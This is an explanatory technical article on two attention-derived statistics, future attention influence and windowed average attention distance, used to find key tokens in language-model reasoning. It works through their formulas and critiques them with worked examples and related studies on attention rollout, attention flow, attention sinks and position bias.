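# Attention received from later tokens as a measure of a token's influence in language models

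## How attention works and how the two statistics are computed

Future attention influence (FAI) and windowed average attention distance (WAAD) are two statistics computed from a language model's attention weights, the numbers that set how much information each position in a text takes from the positions before it. FAI is the average attention that a token receives from later positions. WAAD is how far back a token's attention reaches on average, with every distance above a limit counted as that limit. Li, Dong and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Alibaba introduced both in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (October 2025), which ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted for 2026.

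A model that works through a maths problem writes hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the usual training methods reward or penalise all of them equally, depending on whether the final answer is right. Li and colleagues therefore wanted to find the few tokens on which the rest of a solution depends. Attention weights are an obvious place to look, since the model computes them anyway. Li and colleagues call a token with high FAI an anchor token, and a token at a WAAD peak, typically the first of a new phrase, a preplan token. Both names describe what such tokens are thought to do, which a high score alone does not prove.

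### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word, and it writes by predicting one token at a time from all the tokens so far. At each token's position, the model keeps a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, which starts out representing that token alone. Each layer in a stack then adds to the vector twice, once in an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions, and once in a feed-forward step, which works on each position separately. Engineers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token that could come next.

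By the middle layers, the vector at a position holds much more than the identity of its own token. The vector at the full stop ending a sentence, for example, may hold much of what the sentence was about. A later position that attends to the full stop in layer 20 may therefore be collecting the content of the whole sentence, but the attention weight doesn't show this. Attention weights connect positions, so the common phrase "attention to a token" is harmless only if one remembers that the information stored at a token's position can be quite different from the token itself.

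### How a head sets its weights

Every attention step consists of several attention heads that work side by side. A head computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value vector. The query of one position and the key of another together determine how strongly the first reads the second. The value vector is what the second position then hands over. ("Read" is shorthand for a weighted sum, and implies no comprehension.)

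To get from queries and keys to weights, the head first computes a score for each pair of positions. For a reading position $t$ and an earlier position $s$, the score is the dot product of the query $q_t$ and the key $k_s$, divided by the square root of the key's length $d_k$, which keeps the scores from growing with the size of the vectors. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into shares:

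$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Suppose a position's scores for the three positions it can attend to are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Attention weights always sum to 1.

The sum in the formula stops at $t$ because of the causal mask. Before the softmax, the head sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero, so no position can attend to a token after it. Without the mask, the model could copy the next token from the input during training instead of learning to predict it.

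The table of all weights of one head is its attention map. It has a row for each reading position and a column for each position read. Here is an invented map for a text of four tokens:

| Reading position | Weight on 1 | Weight on 2 | Weight on 3 | Weight on 4 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
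| Column total | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | |

Each row sums to 1 because it shows how one position divides its attention. A column shows the attention one position receives from itself and later positions, so column sums vary. Position 1 receives 2.4 in total, while position 4 receives only 0.1, all from itself. WAAD is computed from rows and FAI from columns, and much of the trouble with FAI comes from this difference.

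Once it has the weights, the head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results:

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, v_s$$

The model joins the outputs of all heads in the layer, multiplies them by the output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position $t$. The attention weight only scales the value vector, so a position with a lower weight can contribute more. For example, a position with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.5 contributes a vector of length 0.3, while a position with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 10 contributes one of length 1.0. Whether either contribution changes the next token depends on the output matrix and all the later layers. FAI and WAAD use only the attention weights $A_{t,s}$.

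### Three alterations that all go by the name of influence

It is useful to define a token's influence as the change in a language model's output when the token, or the information it carries, is altered, and to specify the alteration and the output each time. The everyday sense of influence, that things would have gone differently without the token, is too vague to measure because there are several ways to remove a token.

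A worked solution that Li and colleagues use as an illustration shows why this matters. The problem gives Raymond 40 jewels, Aaron 5 more than half of Raymond's, and Siobhan 2 fewer than Aaron. The model writes that half of 40 is 20, that Aaron has 20 + 5 = 25, and in a second step that Siobhan has 25 − 2 = 23. How influential is the first "25"? (Many models split a number into digits; treat it here as one token.)

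One can change the token and let the model continue from there. If "25" were replaced with "26", the model would most likely conclude that Siobhan has 24. One can compare the final answers or the whole continuations, meaning all the text the model generates after the change. Li and colleagues force each of the model's most probable candidate tokens in turn at a chosen position, let the model continue by always taking the most likely next token, and count how many content words the new continuation shares with the old. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, test whole sentences. They resample the model 100 times from the start of a sentence and examine how the distribution of final answers changes when the replacement sentence differs in meaning. A changed token enters every head in every layer, and all the text after it can change in response, so a token may affect the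 outcome through its immediate neighbours even if no distant position attends to it.

An experimenter can also leave the text unchanged and remove the token's information inside the network. During generation, a model stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens in the key-value cache. If the experimenter deletes the entry for "25" or sets its value vectors to zero, later positions get no information from that position. The model may well still arrive at 23, because the tokens "20 + 5" are still there to read, and the word "jewels" or the full stop after "25" may already have copied the number into its own residual stream. Removing a token's cache entry can therefore leave the answer unchanged even when changing the token in the text would alter it.

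The third option is to change how much later positions attend to the token, for instance by halving or doubling its attention weight in some heads. The softmax makes the weights in a row sum to 1, so if one falls, the others rise. For example, blocking the largest of the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 from above raises the other two to 0.73 and 0.27. Blocking one token therefore also makes the head attend more to every other token, unless the experimenter leaves the other weights unchanged, so that the row sums to less than 1. In that case, setting the weight to zero has exactly the same effect on the later position as zeroing the token's value vector.

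The three alterations can give different correct answers for the same token. FAI records how much later positions attended to a token, on average, during a single unaltered run. Calling the result "influence" is a prediction that tokens with a high average will also matter under one or more of the alterations, and this prediction could hold for one alteration and fail for another.

### Getting the maps out of the model

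Modern software for running language models does not keep attention maps. The plain method builds every head's full map in memory, which takes a lot of memory for long texts because the number of entries grows with the square of the text's length. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Attention backends*, all implementations perform the same computation, but the optimised ones rearrange the mathematics to move less data through memory. They process the map in small blocks and discard each block after use. The page lists several optimised implementations, including FlashAttention 2 and 3.

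A model with 36 layers of 32 heads has 1,152 heads, each with its own attention map. For a text of 1,024 tokens, each map has about a million entries, so at two bytes per entry the full set takes about 2.4 gigabytes. At 8,192 tokens, the maps for a single response take about 155 gigabytes.

Computing FAI or WAAD therefore requires running the model again. Li and colleagues first generate a complete response as usual, then join it to the prompt and run the whole sequence through a plain implementation that keeps the attention maps. One forward pass is enough because the text is already complete, so the model can process all positions in parallel. In both runs, the causal mask stops each position from attending to later ones, so each row of the map comes out the same apart from rounding.

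Li and colleagues analyzed Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model from Alibaba with about four billion parameters, on school-level arithmetic word problems from GSM8K. They chose a base model, which has not gone through instruction tuning, to exclude that tuning as a confounding factor. They sampled responses at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in the choice of each token, and kept only the rows of the maps that belong to the response. They computed statistics on 70 randomly drawn problems and plotted the shortest correct response, which is the one about Siobhan's jewels. Its length keeps the figure legible, but a short correct answer to an easy problem is not very typical of the long reasoning that the method is for.

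Training needs the maps for every response in every batch, so it requires a more elaborate set-up. One copy of the model generates the responses and a second copy is trained on them. Both use fast kernels, and neither stores its maps. Li and colleagues add a third copy only to produce maps, and update its parameters after each training step. To save memory, it returns maps from only five evenly spaced layers in the middle third of the network. In a model of 36 layers, these would be roughly layers 12, 15, 18, 21 and 24, which contain 160 of the 1,152 heads. Generating a response takes one forward pass per token, while producing the maps takes one more pass for the whole response, so the overhead is small. Li and colleagues put it at 2.0 to 3.3 per cent.

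### Sorting the heads by distance

Some attention heads put nearly all their weight on the last few tokens, while others spread it over the whole text or concentrate it on a few distant positions. Averaging over all heads would mix these patterns, so the first step is to sort the heads by where they put their weight.

For each head, Li and colleagues compute a mean backward distance $d$ in two steps:

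$$D_t = \sum_{s \le t} (t-s)\,A_{t,s}, \qquad d = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t \text{ in response}} D_t$$

The first formula multiplies each weight in a row by how many positions back it points, then adds the results. Because the weights sum to 1, the total $D_t$ is an average distance. The second formula averages $D_t$ over the $n$ positions of the response. If positions 1 and 2 in the small map above are the prompt and positions 3 and 4 are the response, row 3 has an average distance of 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.1, and row 4 has 0.2 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.9. The head's mean backward distance is the average of the two, 1.5. Only rows for response positions are averaged, but the weight they place on the prompt is included in the distance.

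Li and colleagues then sort all heads by this number, call the bottom 30 per cent local heads and the top 30 per cent global heads, and ignore the 40 per cent in between. In the example of 1,152 heads, each group has about 345. Because the cutoffs are relative, every model has local and global heads, whether or not its heads fall into two natural groups. Li and colleagues give 30 per cent as an example and do not derive it from anything. Since the formula averages over one response, a head near a cutoff could also change groups from one response to the next.

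A head is called "global" here only because its average attention distance is long. The distance can be long because the head attends to relevant results earlier in the text, or because it puts most of its weight on the very first token. The second pattern is common, and tokens that receive much attention whatever their content are called attention sinks.

The last step before the statistics proper is to average the maps within each group, entry by entry:

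$$\bar{A}^{\text{loc}}_{t,s} = \frac{A^{(1)}_{t,s} + A^{(2)}_{t,s} + \dots + A^{(m)}_{t,s}}{m}$$

Here $A^{(1)}$ to $A^{(m)}$ are the maps of the $m$ local heads. The same average over the global heads gives $\bar{A}^{\text{glob}}$. Averaging reduces several hundred maps to two. Each row of an averaged map still sums to 1, so one can treat the map as that of a single imaginary head. The average weights all heads in a group equally, including heads that contribute almost nothing to the model's output.

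### Windowed average attention distance

WAAD takes a row of the averaged local map and computes its mean backward distance again, with one change. Any distance greater than a limit $W$ counts as $W$:

$$\text{WAAD}_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \bar{A}^{\text{loc}}_{t,s}\, \min(t-s,\, W)$$

Li and colleagues set $W$ to 10 in both the analysis and training. The score therefore ranges from 0, when a token puts all its weight on itself, to 10, when it puts all its weight on positions at least ten tokens back.

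Consider a token in the middle of a stock phrase, such as "way" in "by the way". Suppose its weights are 0.6 on itself, 0.3 on the token before and 0.1 on the one before that. Its WAAD is

$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.5$$

Now consider a token that opens a new step in a calculation, with weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 at distances of 0, 1, 4 and 40. The last distance is over the limit and counts as 10:

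$$0.3 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 10 = 4.0$$

The second token scores eight times as high as the first. Plotting these scores along a response gives a jagged line, and the tokens at its peaks are the preplan tokens.

Without the limit, the second token would score 0.2 + 0.8 + 12 = 13.0, and 12 of the 13 points would come from a single distant position. If that position were 400 tokens back, the score would jump to 121, although the share of attention that leaves the neighbourhood is 0.3 in both cases. With the limit, the score is 4.0 in both cases. Li and colleagues say they use the limit because a late token has far more earlier tokens to attend to than an early one, and an unclipped average would largely reflect that difference. Because of the limit, WAAD measures roughly how much of a token's attention goes beyond the last few words, but does not distinguish attention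 to the previous sentence from attention to the start of the problem.

Row $t$ of an attention map comes from the computation that takes token $t$ as input and predicts token $t+1$. The model chose token $t$ one step earlier, using row $t-1$. Li and colleagues describe a WAAD peak as the model retrieving distant context to generate the introductory token. By their formula, however, a peak at position $t$ occurs when the introductory token is already in the input, so the attention to distant context helps predict the token after it. They may have shifted the rows by one in their code, but neither the definition nor their account of the procedure mentions it. A difference of one position hardly matters for finding roughly where a phrase begins, but it matters more for the claim that the model first looks back and then writes the opening word.

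The choice of 10 has some support from experiment. When Li and colleagues tried windows of 5, 8, 10, 12 and 20 in training, 10 gave the best average on their maths benchmarks. This says that the value works for that purpose with that model. It is no evidence that phrases have a natural length of about ten tokens. (Readers who go to the paper's appendix will find WAAD under the name "Windowed Attention Activation Density" and FAI as "Forward Attention Influence". These are the same statistics.)

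### Future attention influence

FAI uses the averaged global map, and it goes down a column where WAAD goes along a row. For a token at position $s$, it takes the attention weights that later positions give to $s$ and averages them:

$$\text{FAI}_s = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}(s)|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}(s)} \bar{A}^{\text{glob}}_{t,s}$$

The average is taken over the set $\mathcal{T}(s)$, which contains all response positions from $s + H_{\text{lo}}$ to $s + H_{\text{hi}}$, or to the end of the text if that comes first. The lower horizon $H_{\text{lo}}$ excludes the nearest positions, which would tend to attend to the token simply because it is close. The upper horizon $H_{\text{hi}}$ limits how far ahead the average extends.

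Suppose a token has five later positions within its horizon, which attend to it with weights of 0.02, 0.10, 0.01, 0.06 and 0.01. Their sum is 0.20, so their average, the token's FAI, is 0.04. A second token also has five later positions, but one attends to it with a weight of 0.20 and the other four don't attend to it at all. Its FAI is also 0.04. The first token fits the word "anchor", which suggests something that later text returns to repeatedly. The second is more like a number that the model uses only once, for one subtraction. FAI ranks the two equally, so it can't show which matters more to the answer, and for an arithmetic problem it may easily be the second.

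In their analysis, Li and colleagues compute FAI over all tokens from the current one to the end of the response, but in the training runs they count only attention from tokens 10 to 100 positions later. A token can therefore score high on one version and low on the other. Suppose 100 tokens follow a word, and the first five each give it an attention weight of 0.20 while the other 95 give it none. Over the whole response, the average is 1.00 divided by 100, or 0.01 (leaving aside the weight the word gives itself, which the analysis setting seems to include). With a lower horizon of 10, the average is zero because all the attention came from tokens fewer than 10 positions later. The upper horizon also excludes some attention. If the model does not attend again to a definition at the top of a long solution until 300 tokens later, that later attention counts in the analysis but not in training.

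The pool of heads also differs, because the training runs take their attention maps from five layers in the middle of the network. The paper's findings about the properties of high-FAI tokens and about the gains from training on high-FAI tokens therefore use different measurements, though the scores are related and the sets of tokens probably overlap. When Li and colleagues compared horizons in training, a lower horizon of 10 gave a better benchmark average than 0, 5, 15 or 20, and an upper horizon of 100 did better than 50, 150, 200 or the end of the response. The upper horizon used in the analysis was among those they tried, but they did not keep it for training.

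A variant of FAI uses receiver heads instead of heads selected by distance. *Thought Anchors* identified these as heads in which a few earlier positions receive far more attention from later text than the rest. Li and colleagues compute FAI with each set of heads and compare the results. Because the averaging is the same, the comparison tests how much the results depend on the choice of heads, but not whether attention reflects influence.

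### The authors' caveat

Li and colleagues caution that attention maps are not complete causal explanations of a model's behaviour. The definitions of the two statistics support this caution. Neither formula includes value vectors or tracks information that passes from one position to another through a third, and neither statistic involves changing part of the computation to measure the effect.

Other parts of the paper make stronger claims. The section that defines FAI ends by saying that it reflects a capacity that "causally governs the model's planning and execution rhythm", and the abstract calls attention "a mechanistic blueprint of reasoning itself". The later abstract on the ICML site for *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* omits the blueprint phrase, describes attention as a natural substrate for interpretation, and calls preplan-and-anchor a "regularity" rather than a "mechanism".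 The milder wording fits the evidence better. The claim about causal governance rests on the forced-token test, in which the experimenters replace one word with another and let the model continue. This test can show that the choice of word at a high-FAI position affects the text that follows, but not whether it does so because later positions attend to it so much. Testing that would require keeping the word and intervening on the attention it receives.

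## What the arithmetic alone does to the scores

FAI and WAAD differ from token to token even when the content of the text plays no part, because they also depend on the causal mask, the length of the text and the choice of horizon. Applying the formulas to attention maps that ignore content, such as one in which every position divides its attention evenly among all the positions it can attend to, shows how large these differences are. The figures below for FAI, WAAD and the sorting of heads come from such calculations with the published formulas, and Li and colleagues do not report them.

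### FAI when all tokens are alike

Under uniform attention, position $t$ gives a weight of $1/t$ to itself and to each position before it. Position 110 gives every token about 0.009, while position 1,000 gives every token 0.001. An early token therefore receives some large weights that a late token cannot receive. In a text of 1,000 tokens, prompt included, the scores come out as follows:

| Position of the token | Column total | FAI to the end of the text | FAI with a horizon of 10 to 100 |
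|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.31 | 0.0026 | 0.0066 |
| 500 | 0.69 | 0.0014 | 0.0018 |
| 900 | 0.11 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |

The column total at position 100 is about 22 times the total at position 900. FAI divides by the number of later positions, which reduces the ratio to 2.4. The horizon that Li and colleagues use in training raises it to 6.3, because the score at position 100 then averages only rows 110 to 200, which all spread their attention over relatively few tokens. In training, they also treat the 40 per cent of tokens with the highest FAI as anchors. Under uniform attention, these would be the first 40 per cent of the response, regardless of its content.

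Many heads give more weight to nearby tokens, which pushes the scores in the other direction. Suppose the weight on a token is 0.1 divided by its distance, and the rest of each row's weight goes to the first token of the prompt. A token with 100 successors then receives an average weight of 0.0052 from them. A token with only five successors receives an average of 0.046, about nine times as much, because all five are close enough to give it large weights.

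In their analysis, Li and colleagues compute FAI to the end of the response and find that high-FAI tokens become denser towards the final answer. They attribute this to the need to consolidate earlier reasoning. That may be right, but averaging over fewer and fewer later tokens would also produce a rise. Cutting off the second half of a response would distinguish the two explanations, because the causal mask leaves the remaining rows of the attention maps unchanged. If the tokens just before the cut now score as anchors, even though they are in the middle of the reasoning, the rise is an artefact of averaging.

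The horizon of 10 to 100 weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. With the same falling weights, a token with exactly ten successors scores 0.010 and a token with a hundred or more scores 0.0026. The last ten tokens have no score, since no token comes ten or more places after them, and a program has to fill in some value, presumably zero. In a short worked solution, these ten tokens usually include the final answer, such as the closing "23" in the one about Siobhan's jewels.

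These large nearby weights may also explain why a lower horizon of 0 did worse in training than one of 10. The benchmark average was 34.8 with a lower horizon of 0, compared with 38.2 with 10 and 37.1 without any extra credit.

### WAAD is two quantities added together

The limit in WAAD splits it into a near part and a far part. With $W = 10$, and with $a_d$ for the weight at distance $d$,

$$\text{WAAD}_t = \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,a_d \;+\; 10 \sum_{d \ge 10} a_d$$

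The near part is an ordinary average distance over the last few words. The far part is ten times the share of attention that goes further back than that, no matter how far. In the earlier example of a token that opens a new step in a calculation, the score of 4.0 is made up of a near part of 1.0 and a far part of 3.0.

The limit works as Li and colleagues intend. Under uniform attention, the unclipped average distance is 49.5 at position 100 and 499.5 at position 1,000, a tenfold difference unrelated to the text. With the limit, the two scores are 9.45 and 9.95.

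But it doesn't help with attention to the first token, where a weight of 0.2 adds 2.0 to the score. The "way" in "by the way" scored 0.5. If a fifth of its attention moved to the first token and the rest kept its proportions, the score would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 2.0 = 2.4, nearly five times as high, although the phrase is as predictable as before. Attention to the first token can create peaks when its share changes from token to token, whereas a constant share would raise all scores alike and leave the peaks where they are.

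This problem is small in heads with a short average distance. A head with an average distance of 10 at position 300 can give the first token at most 10/299 of its attention, or about 3 per cent. But Li and colleagues define local heads as the bottom 30 per cent by average distance, and do not say how far back the longest-range of these attends. Computing the near and far parts separately, and leaving the first token out of the far part, would show how serious the problem is in any given model.

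### Sorting heads by distance favours attention sinks

The same weight on the first token has a much larger effect on the sorting of heads, because the distance used there has no limit. Consider three heads at position 300:

- One head puts 0.7 of its weight on the first token. Its average distance is at least 0.7 × 299 = 209, wherever the other 0.3 goes.
- Another divides its attention evenly over the whole text, for an average distance of about 150.
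- The third puts 0.9 of its weight on an intermediate result 60 tokens back and the rest on itself, for an average distance of 54.

The third head is the kind FAI is meant to draw on, but it ranks last. At position 1,000, the first head's distance grows to at least 699, while the third head's stays at 54. Heads with a strong sink therefore rank even higher in longer responses.

The first token belongs to the prompt, so it does not appear among the anchors of a response, but it still distorts the selection of global heads. Heads that put most of their attention on a sink are classed as global, and they may displace heads that retrieve particular results from a moderate distance. Li and colleagues mention sinks only in their review of earlier work and describe no step that removes them before sorting the heads. A simple way to remove them would be to drop the first column from each map and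 rescale the rows to sum to 1 before computing the distances. This could change the groups considerably. If the first head in the example gives its other 0.3 to the token just before, its distance falls from 209 to 1, which moves it from the global group to the local one.

Some evidence suggests that the sorting is still useful, at least for training. When Li and colleagues computed FAI from all heads instead of only the global ones, the benchmark average after training fell from 38.2 to 36.7. It is an open question whether the global heads would work even better without the sinks.

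### Information that travels through other positions

The calculations so far treat each column of an attention map as a token, but a position may also hold content copied from earlier positions. From the second layer on, a token therefore affects later tokens both directly and through the positions in between, as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*.

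Suppose that only the full stop two places after the number "25" attends to it, and that all later tokens get the number by attending to the full stop. With a lower horizon of 10, the FAI of "25" is zero, and the full stop looks like the anchor.

One remedy is to follow the information through all the layers. Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, describe two established scores that do this, both from a 2020 paper by Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema. Each score starts by averaging the heads in a layer and mixing the resulting map half and half with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual stream carrying each position's own vector forward:

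$$W_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{A}_\ell + I\right)$$

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices over all $L$ layers, $W_L \cdots W_2 W_1$. The entry in row $t$ and column $s$ is the score of token $s$ for position $t$. It equals the product of the weights along each route from $s$ to $t$, summed over all routes. Attention flow treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes, and the score is the most water that could flow from $s$ in the first layer to $t$ in the last.

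In the small invented map of four tokens, position 4 gives positions 1 to 4 weights of 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. If two layers both have this map and we multiply them without the residual stream, the last row becomes 0.69, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.01. Position 1 overtakes position 2 because position 2 got most of its own content from position 1. With the half-and-half rule, the last row is 0.27, 0.36, 0.06 and 0.30. Position 1 still gains weight, and position 4 keeps a good part of its own content.

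### Counting the routes

Rollout and flow add up routes, and early tokens have far more of them. A route may stay where it is in some layers and move forward in others, but it can never go back. From the token just before the answer position in a model with 28 layers, there are 28 routes, one for each layer in which the single move can happen. From two tokens back there are 406: 28 that make the move in one jump and 378 that make it in two steps in different layers. In general, the number of routes from $s$ to $t$ is

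$$N(s,t) = \binom{t-s+L-1}{L-1}$$

For a token 100 positions back, this comes to about $3 \times 10^{27}$.

To isolate this effect, Jin and colleagues consider a network in which every connection has the same weight $c$, and they prove what each score then reports. They include two further scores, which treat each connection as an electrical wire with conductance $c$, and hence with a resistance of $1/c$. Effective conductance lets current spread over all the wires between a token and the answer position. RIFT, the score that Jin and colleagues propose, uses only the single route with the least total resistance. For 28 layers, the results are:

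| Score | Token just before the answer position | Token 100 positions back |
|---|---|---|
| RIFT | $c/28$ | $c/28$ |
| Attention flow | $2c$ | $101c$ |
| Effective conductance | between $2c/28$ and $2c$ | between $101c/28$ and $101c$ |
| Attention rollout | $28\,c^{28}$ | about $3 \times 10^{27}\,c^{28}$ |

RIFT gives every token the same score, $c/L$, because every route crosses exactly $L$ connections and so has resistance $L/c$.

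For attention flow, let $n = t - s + 1$ be the number of positions from the token to the answer position, including both. Water leaving $s$ in the first layer can reach the answer only through these $n$ positions, and each pipe carries at most $c$, so the flow cannot exceed $nc$. The flow reaches this limit if the model has at least two layers. An amount $c$ can then move from $s$ to each of the $n$ positions in the first layer, stay there through any middle layers, and move to the answer position in the last layer, with no two routes sharing a pipe.

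The effective conductance can be bounded using the same $n$ routes. Dividing one unit of current equally among them puts a current of $1/n$ on each of $nL$ wires. The energy lost in a wire is the current squared divided by the conductance, so the total is $nL \times 1/(n^2c) = L/(nc)$. Real current spreads in the way that loses the least energy, and that least energy is the effective resistance, so the resistance is at most $L/(nc)$. It is also at least $1/(nc)$, because the whole unit has to cross the $n$ wires out of $s$, and splitting it equally among them loses the least energy. Taking reciprocals gives a conductance between $nc/L$ and $nc$. Any current that starts at $s$ could also start one token earlier and enter the same wires of the next layer with the same energy loss, so an earlier token's conductance is never lower than a later one's.

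Rollout multiplies the weights along each route and adds up the products. Each of the $N(s,t)$ products equals $c^L$, so the score is $N(s,t)\,c^L$. The count $N(s,t)$ is a polynomial of degree $L-1$ in the distance between $s$ and $t$, so with 28 layers the score grows roughly with the 27th power of that distance.

No trained model has equal weights throughout, since every row has to sum to 1, and Jin and colleagues use this case only as a baseline. Their second argument, which applies to attention flow, doesn't assume equal weights. Any flow that starts at $s$ enters the answer position in the last layer from some position between the two. The flow therefore cannot exceed the total weight that the answer position gives to this stretch of text in the last layer. Moving $s$ earlier lengthens the stretch and raises this limit. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, the flow equalled the limit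 exactly. In 383 of 384 test prompts on Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens strictly from earliest to latest. Rollout favoured the tokens nearest the answer when computed across the first two layers, and the earliest tokens when computed across all 28.

### Why a PageRank-style score ends at the first token

Another way to include indirect attention is to apply a single map repeatedly, as Google's PageRank does with links between web pages. Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025) do this for models that process images in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*. They read each row of a map as the probabilities of moving from one token to another, and define a token's score, TokenRank, as the share of time that an endless walk with these probabilities spends on it. Summing a column is equivalent to taking only the first step of the walk from a random starting point. FAI is a column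 average, so it also counts only one step.

The later steps helped a little on images. Erel and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise what an image showed from its attention scores alone. With the vision model DINOv2, its accuracy rose from 91.3 per cent using column sums to 93.3 per cent using TokenRank. Blocking the highest-ranked tokens also hurt image classification slightly more when the ranking came from TokenRank.

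In a language model with a causal mask, the same method is useless because it ultimately gives the first token a score of 1 and every other token a score of 0. The first token can attend only to itself, so a walk that reaches it never leaves. Every other token gives the first token some weight, because the softmax never produces an exact zero, so every walk eventually reaches it. In the map of four tokens, the chance that a walk from position 4 is at position 1 is 0.20 after one step, 0.69 after two, 0.89 after three and 0.96 after four.

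PageRank guarantees a usable ranking by letting the walk occasionally jump to a random page, and Erel and colleagues recommend the same for attention maps that need it. With a jump in 15 per cent of steps, the first of the four tokens still gets a score of 0.81. Removing the first token and rescaling the rows doesn't help either, because the second token can then attend only to itself and takes the first token's place.

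### What keeps real models from collapsing

Wu and colleagues prove that the collapse also happens when each layer has a different map. Their model has only attention layers and no residual stream, and they assume that the query, key and value matrices stay bounded. As the number of layers increases, the share of every position's content that comes from the first token approaches 1, and the share from any other token shrinks exponentially. Limiting each position to a window of recent tokens slows this but does not prevent it. If every position can attend to all of a prefix of several tokens, including positions inside the prefix, the content ends up coming from across the prefix.

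Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, works out the exact shape for uniform attention, which is roughly what a model has before training, when queries and keys are still random. Let $x$ be a token's place in a long text, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. With one layer, the last position takes equally from everywhere. With two, a token also contributes through every position $y$ after it, each of which gives it a share proportional to $1/y$, and adding these up gives $\ln(1/x)$. With $H$ layers, the influence at $x$ is

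$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln \frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

The factorial makes this extremely small except near the start. For a text of 2,048 tokens and a model with 24 layers, Chowdhury's exact formula for separate tokens assigns about 99.99 per cent of the influence to the first token.

The residual stream keeps trained models from behaving like this. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three effects on the rollout. The causal mask shifts influence towards the beginning. A strong residual stream keeps it at recent positions, because each position passes on more of its own content. Positional encodings, which mark each token's position, also shift influence towards recent positions if they favour nearby tokens. Together these effects often produce a U-shape, with more influence at both ends than in the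 middle.

The balance depends on how much each attention step changes the residual stream. The half-and-half rule puts this share at one half in every layer. Herasimchyk and colleagues measure it instead, from the length of the residual stream before and after the step and the length of what attention adds:

$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert X_{\text{after}} \rVert + \lVert \text{update} \rVert - \lVert X_{\text{before}} \rVert}{2\,\lVert X_{\text{after}} \rVert}$$

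For an update a tenth as long as the residual stream and at right angles to it, the formula gives a share of about 0.05. If every layer had this share, a position in a 36-layer model would keep about 16 per cent of its own content on the direct path through all the layers. With a share of one half, it would keep one part in 69 billion. Adding the residual stream to the calculation therefore makes little difference when its weight is far too low. Herasimchyk and colleagues also prove that, as the number of layers grows without limit, the rollout collapses onto the first token if the shares add up to infinity, but not if their sum stays finite. Any fixed share above zero therefore still leads to collapse.

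They then compared the three versions of rollout with measured influence in pretrained models of 3 to 176 billion parameters. Influence here is how strongly the probability of the predicted next token responds to a tiny change in an input token's vector, averaged over many texts. The distance between a predicted and a measured profile is how far, on average, the predicted influence would have to move along the text to match the measured one, as a fraction of the text's length. Over 30 combinations of model and text collection, this distance was 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 for the half-and-half rule and 0.09 with measured shares. Attention-only rollout puts practically all influence on the first token, so the 0.62 also implies that measured influence lay, on average, somewhat past the middle of the text.

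For the models in their comparison that use a positional encoding called ALiBi, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed all content from the attention scores and kept only the causal mask and the distance penalty. The predicted profiles still came within 0.02 to 0.15 of the measured ones on their main text collection, so position and architecture alone can account for most of the average profile. But the profile is averaged over a thousand texts, so it can't be used to tell which words matter in any one of them.

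Chowdhury also found the U-shape in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, and the predicted and measured rankings of positions correlated at 0.99. After training, the broad shape remained, with added spikes where one document ended and the next began. Chowdhury overstates the result in calling this geometry the true origin of attention sinks. In the uniform maps behind the formula, no row gives the first token more weight than any other token. The first token's advantage comes only from multiplying the maps across layers, whereas a sink receives a large weight within a single map.

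If early or recent tokens do have more influence, a score that varies with position is partly right, and removing all trace of position from FAI would also remove some signal. Whether they do seems to depend on the text and on how the tokens are altered. Jin and colleagues tested distance as a score in its own right. When they replaced single tokens in short prompts, the size of the effect was almost unrelated to the token's distance from the answer, with average correlations between −0.19 and 0.12. The relevant facts could appear almost anywhere in those prompts, so position could predict little. It may predict more in a worked solution, where later steps build on earlier ones. Li and colleagues compare their anchors in training with random tokens, high-entropy tokens and several other selections, but not with tokens selected by position alone.

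## Patterns seen in the attention maps of reasoning text

In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, published years before WAAD, Vig and Belinkov (2019) ran 10,000 Wikipedia sentences through GPT-2 small, an early model with 12 layers of 12 heads. For each head, they computed the average distance between a token and the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention. Li and colleagues sort heads by nearly the same quantity. The main difference is that Vig and Belinkov left out attention to the first token, which received 57 per cent of all attention on average and over 97 per cent in some heads. They thought that heads attend to the first token by default when no other token is relevant.

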